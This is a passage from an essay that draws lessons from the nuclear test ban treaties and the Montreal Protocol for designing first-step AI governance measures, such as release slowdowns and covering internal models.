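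Kennedy saw a test ban as a first step to disarmament, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But to win the support of American military chiefs, his administration had to accept their conditions on further testing. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but also a "deeper failure", because it made underground tests routine. Underground testing continued for three more decades. Diplomats did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force, as Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* noted.

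Public pressure faded after 1963. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) traces this decline to 1980. Wittner's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* attributes it partly to the treaty, since fallout was no longer a major public concern. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* lists other causes, including exhaustion, better relations with the Soviet Union, and the Vietnam War.

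The treaty also had benefits. Wittner thinks it proved that arms control was possible and opened the way to later treaties, including the Nonproliferation Treaty. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, says it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty also may not have replaced anything better, because talks on a full ban had already failed.

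### What would make a measure a step

In AI, the closest parallel to underground nuclear testing is a model that a company uses only internally. If governments control only public releases, people may see fewer hacking incidents and harmful chatbots while companies continue automating research privately. Pressure for stronger rules could then fall even as the danger rose. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to prefer measures that cover training and internal research from the start.

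The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that companies delay their next frontier release by two weeks and lengthen the required interval by two weeks after each release, up to a ceiling such as 12 or 24 weeks. If one company defected, the others could shorten their intervals again. The gradual tightening and the reciprocity are sensible, but the rule would limit only public releases. The same schedule would slow development itself if it applied to the use of new models in research.

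The two treaties support some features of a good first step better than others.

| Feature | Evidence from the treaties | What remains an argument for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tightening | Montreal's members repeatedly strengthened its limits, though they had to agree each time | That rivals would accept limits that tighten automatically |
| An offer of reciprocity | The United States matched a Soviet halt in 1958 but not in 1985 | That China would match an American slowdown |
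| Reusable verification | Disputes over inspections blocked a full test ban | That tools built for domestic rules would satisfy a rival |
| Rewards for joining and costs for staying out | Montreal combined aid with trade restrictions and eventually included every country | That access to chips would attract China as well as smaller countries |
| Coverage of hidden activity | Testing moved underground after 1963 | That companies would shift their riskiest work to internal models |

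The export ban in the Sanders bill resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restriction, but that restriction worked alongside financial help and a treaty that countries could realistically join.

Time is the largest difference between these cases and AI. Members of the Montreal Protocol took nine years to go from their first limits to ending CFC use in rich countries, and moving from a partial to a comprehensive test ban took 33 years. An American pause might gain one year. A first AI measure would therefore have to include the terms of the next one, because governments may not have time to negotiate them from scratch.
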